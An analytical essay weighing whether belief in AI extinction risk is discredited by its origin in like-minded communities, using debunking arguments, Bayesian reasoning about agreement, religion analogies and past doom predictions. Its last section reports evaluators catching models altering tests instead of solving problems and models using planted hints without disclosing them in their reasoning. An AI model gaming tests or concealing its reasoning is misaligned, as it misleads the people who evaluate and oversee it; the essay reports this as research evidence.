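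1. People accept AI extinction risk because of their friends and long immersion among believers.
2. Friends and immersion would produce the belief whether or not it was true.
3. A belief is unjustified if the process behind it would have produced it whether or not it was true.

The conclusion is that belief in AI extinction risk is unjustified. The philosopher Guy Kahane, who set out the general form of such arguments in 2011, calls a process like the one in the second premise "off-track". Even if the argument works, it shows only that believers lack a good reason for their belief, not that AI is safe. The belief may still be true, just as a temperature forecast made by rolling dice may turn out to be right.

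Philosophy Talk's *Gods, Psychology, and Occam's Razor* describes two responses to learning that a religious belief has a psychological cause. The New Atheists say the believer should give it up, just as people stop trusting a visual illusion once they know how it works. Defenders of religion such as William Lane Craig reply that this is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from. The comparison with an illusion is fair only if the believer has no other grounds for the belief. Someone who sees a stick look bent in water can check by taking it out.

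### Friends as the cause

Friends led some people to the belief, including Catherine, whose friends drew her into a subject she hadn't chosen. But Max was convinced before he met anyone in the field, and Hinton and Bengio changed their minds after seeing new systems. Most of the Americans who tell pollsters they are worried about AI have presumably never been to a rationalist meetup. An explanation that covers only committed members can therefore debunk their belief but not other people's.

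The word "because" in the first premise can also refer to either what led someone to a belief or what justifies it. A student may go to a geometry class because her friend is going, and learn a proof of Pythagoras's theorem there. The friendship helps explain how she came to believe the theorem, but the proof justifies her belief. The debunking argument applies only where friendship took the place of good reasons. Catherine is a poor example because she argued with her friends before she agreed with them. A better example would be someone who picked up the opinion over dinner and never examined it.

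Having arguments for a belief doesn't settle the matter, though. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen studied at Oxford and accepted a distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is. Most philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard rejected it. Cohen could defend his view, but he suspected that he would have found the opposite arguments just as convincing if he had gone to Harvard.

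Roger White discusses cases like Cohen's in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010) and concludes that a belief's origin, by itself, usually undermines it less than people suppose. Cohen should be troubled partly because equally able philosophers heard the same arguments and disagreed, which would be a problem even if he had no idea why. By the same reasoning, a believer from Oxford's effective altruism group should worry less about having made friends there than about the superforecasters who spent months studying the arguments and still thought extinction very unlikely.

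### What agreement among friends is worth

The second premise is about how much a group's opinions depend on the truth, which is a matter of degree. Suppose a friend had an 80% chance of coming to believe in the danger if it were real and a 40% chance if it weren't. Her belief would be twice as likely if the danger were real, so learning of it should double your odds that it is. If her chance were 80% either way, learning of her belief should not change your odds. The second premise claims that everyone in the community was just as likely to come to believe in the danger whether or not it was real.

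A newcomer might start by giving the danger a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Five friends tell her they believe in it, and each independent opinion should double her odds. If all five reached their views independently, her odds become 32 to 99, or a probability of about 24%. If all five are repeating one book, she has heard only one independent opinion, and her odds should rise only to 2 to 99, or about 2%. If they drew on two separate sources, her probability should be about 4%.

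She would probably find the five conversations equally persuasive in all of these cases. Many members also learned the argument from Yudkowsky or Bostrom, but people who share a source can still judge the argument separately. Mathematicians who check a proof all read the same paper, and their agreement is valuable because any of them might have found a mistake. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman described the opposite extreme, a guru whose followers accept whatever he says. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word, however many of them there are. The newcomer should therefore ask her friends which parts of the argument they doubt, and be wary of any who can't name one.

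When people who reject an argument leave a group, agreement among those who stay can look more impressive than it is. If 100 students hear the argument and only the 20 who accept it keep coming to the weekly dinner, a visitor a year later finds 20 believers out of 20, when the informative figure is 20 out of 100. The Centre for Effective Altruism wrote in 2018, in a passage Techdirt quotes, that getting a few people all the way through its recruiting funnel mattered more than moving everyone one stage along. That may be a sensible way to find committed staff, but it makes their agreement weak evidence for what they believe.

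Members reply that their communities are unusually good at finding mistakes. *The AI Messiah*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared the case for alignment research to a stranger's warning that God may arrive in 20 years or in 200 and that everyone must prepare. One commenter answered that people working on AI risk reason better than most millenarians (people who expect a sudden transformation of the world) because they think for longer and invite criticism. Most millenarians presumably thought well of their own reasoning too, so this reply needs a track record that outsiders can check. The forecasting tournament provides little support, since participants' accuracy on short-term questions had no clear relationship with how likely they thought extinction was.

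People also dispute how freely members can disagree. Brennan says Yudkowsky surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and discourages social isolation. *Is Rationalism a Religion*, a critical post on LessWrong, says that most rationalists find the Sequences obviously correct and that disagreeing with them is somewhat taboo. Both accounts may be accurate, because a leader can welcome objections that his readers hesitate to make. Either way, the second premise is too strong. Friends in these communities pass on real arguments and sometimes change their minds, so their agreement is some evidence that a belief is true, though much less than their number suggests.

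### The comparison with religion

Critics often support the second premise by comparing AI risk with religion, and some of the resemblances are close. The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025) calls Lighthaven a temple and compares its Tuesday readings of the Sequences to Bible study. Each December, hundreds of people in the Bay Area celebrate the winter solstice with songs about technology and warnings about the end of humanity. Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, told the newspaper that religion consists of text, story and ritual, and that rationalists have all three.

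*Is Rationalism a Religion* concedes that nothing in the worldview is supernatural, but doubts that this matters much. It argues that people who think about building a nearly all-powerful being and living forever will feel and act much like people who think about heaven, and that anyone who takes the danger seriously would be irrational not to organise their life around it. This explains well why the belief affects people so strongly, but someone who correctly believed that the world was in danger would feel the same urgency.

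Scott Alexander had objected to such comparisons ten years earlier in *Is Everything A Religion?* (2015). He showed that they work for almost anything, including not stepping in front of buses, which can be said to have a commandment, a ritual of looking both ways and a priesthood of crossing guards. But he agreed that some causes are more like religions than others. People build friendships, tastes and identities around environmentalism, which they seldom do around gun control. He preferred to call such causes communities, and admitted that their members tend to take evidence against a core belief as an attack on themselves. Critics can make more use of that admission than of the word "religion", because it describes one way a group can fail to correct a false belief.

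Yudkowsky made a similar concession in *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*, a 2007 essay. He argued that any group with an unusual goal drifts towards cultish behaviour unless it keeps working against the drift, just as a house warms up in summer without air conditioning. This happens however worthy the goal is, and even if the group calls it "rationality". He recommended asking how cultish a group is, and where, instead of whether it is a cult. If he is right, true and false causes both produce devoted followers and hostility to outsiders, so a critic can't infer much about AI from seeing them. Members can't take much comfort from the essay either. When one reader suggested that a group devoted to reason is at least open to criticism, another pointed out that it could redefine reason to exclude the critic's methods.

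A reader of *Is Rationalism a Religion* asked what anyone would do differently if the answer were yes. One reasonable answer is that they should discount agreement among members more heavily, but not measurements or proofs, which are worth the same whether or not the people presenting them take part in the community.

*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) finds six stages in both millenarian stories and AI forecasts: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. From this similarity, Thelot infers that the warnings matter less for policy and are more interesting as an expression of old anxieties. But one of Thelot's own examples of a rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid. A real asteroid would fit the story equally well, and governments would be foolish to ignore it for that reason. Religion News Service similarly observes that both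 kinds of prophecy are conditional, since believers can repent and developers can align AI with human values, but ordinary warnings, such as a doctor's warning about smoking, are conditional too.

### A century of failed predictions

The best critical case relies on the track record of past predictions rather than on a resemblance. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor argues that Western societies have been predicting their own destruction by technology since the First World War. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. Later generations expected nuclear fallout to poison the whole planet, overpopulation to cause mass starvation in the 1970s, and industry to run out of raw materials.

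Landau-Taylor sees the same sequence each time. Scholars show that a catastrophe is possible in principle, then they or their popularisers start claiming that it is coming soon, often using models built on weak assumptions. After 20 or 30 years the public loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument. If he is right, the demand for such stories would have produced a popular fear of AI whether or not AI was dangerous. His account offers historical evidence for the second premise. He still thinks people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, and accepts that technology's power to destroy has grown.

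Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough sense of how much the record should count. Under this rule, after *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). Landau-Taylor's essay covers about five popular predictions before AI, which gives 1/7, or 14%. Thelot cites a list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse, most of them religious, and 200 failures give 1/202, or about 0.5%. The rule is crude because it assumes that prophets are as likely to be always right as always wrong. But the two results differ so much that the record can't settle much until people agree on which predictions resemble the one about AI.

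The record is also biased, since nobody could have survived to write down a correct prediction of extinction. Some predictions may have failed because people acted on them. Landau-Taylor himself mentions that rich countries paid to clean up industrial waste and replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalls Yudkowsky's failed prediction that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. His essay *The Genetic Fallacy* sensibly advises readers to put technical arguments before speculation about anyone's motives, and to doubt, but not simply reject, everything they learned from a source that has lost credibility. A reader who accepted the danger from AI on Yudkowsky's word should therefore work through the argument again without relying on him.

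### Sceptics, enthusiasts and leavers

People who dismiss the danger of AI also have like-minded friends, and often have money at stake. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI, argues in *AI Will Save the World* (2023) that people own and control AI like any other technology. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* reports that he called those who fear AI a "cult", and describes the backlash he belongs to as becoming "its own religion of the engineers". If wealth and like-minded company discredit a belief, they discredit his at least as much as a safety researcher's.

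Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. The three run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, and critics tell them they are helping to destroy the world, so they have obvious motives for wanting the book to be wrong. But readers can check the book for evidence themselves, so those motives hardly matter to that objection. Believers' arguments should also be judged on their merits.

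The example about friends also works in reverse. Suppose a former fellow who puts the risk at 10% joins a start-up, where five colleagues tell him the danger is nonsense, and each opinion would by itself halve his odds. His estimate should fall to about 0.3% if they reached their views independently, but only to about 5% if they all heard the same podcast. A person who drops a belief among new friends may have examined it no more carefully than when he adopted it among old ones, even though leaving a community can feel like waking up. The newly married student in Lofland and Stark's study stopped believing in much the same way, and almost everyone now would say he reached the right conclusion.

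If everyone's friends influence their beliefs, the debunking argument doesn't favor disbelief over belief. Under that argument, each person should return to the estimate they would have made without their friends, then add whatever evidence doesn't depend on those friends. That should reduce confidence most among people who are nearly certain either way mainly because everyone they know is.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the communities

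A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* identifies three questions the book leaves open: how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI. Tests of AI systems by outside evaluators, such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute, bear on parts of these questions.

Both bodies have some ties to the communities. METR began as a team at a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, whom the New York Times lists among people influenced by rationalist thought. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government but hires from the same small field. Their staff may choose tests that interest people worried about AI and describe the results in ways that reflect that worry. They have much less control over whether a model completes a task, and companies with an interest in disputing a result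 can often run the same test.

METR has found that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles within months. This bears on the step from "possible" to "soon", which Landau-Taylor thinks prophets of doom always skip. The finding makes it much easier to believe that highly capable AI will arrive within a few years than it was when Yudkowsky first wrote about it. However, most of the tasks involve software, and the finding provides no evidence that such systems would be hostile.

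Evidence about unintended behaviour is more directly relevant to alignment. Evaluators have repeatedly caught models exploiting flaws in how a test is scored, for example by altering the test instead of solving the problem. This supports the claim that training can produce systems that pursue aims nobody intended, so that claim no longer depends on a thought experiment. But cheating on a test is very different from trying to take over the world, and evaluators detected the cheating in these cases.

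The reasoning an AI system writes out before it answers can be incomplete. When experimenters have slipped a hint into a question, models have often used the hint without mentioning it. This weakens the hope that developers will notice a dangerous system from its written reasoning and stop it, though it doesn't show that any model is hiding a dangerous aim.

These findings provide little evidence about whether a misaligned superhuman AI could defeat humanity, because no such system exists to test. Tests of today's models can show some of the means it might use, but not whether governments and companies could stop it. Anyone who answers that question confidently is relying on argument and analogy, so friends' opinions are likely to have more influence on this question than on any other.
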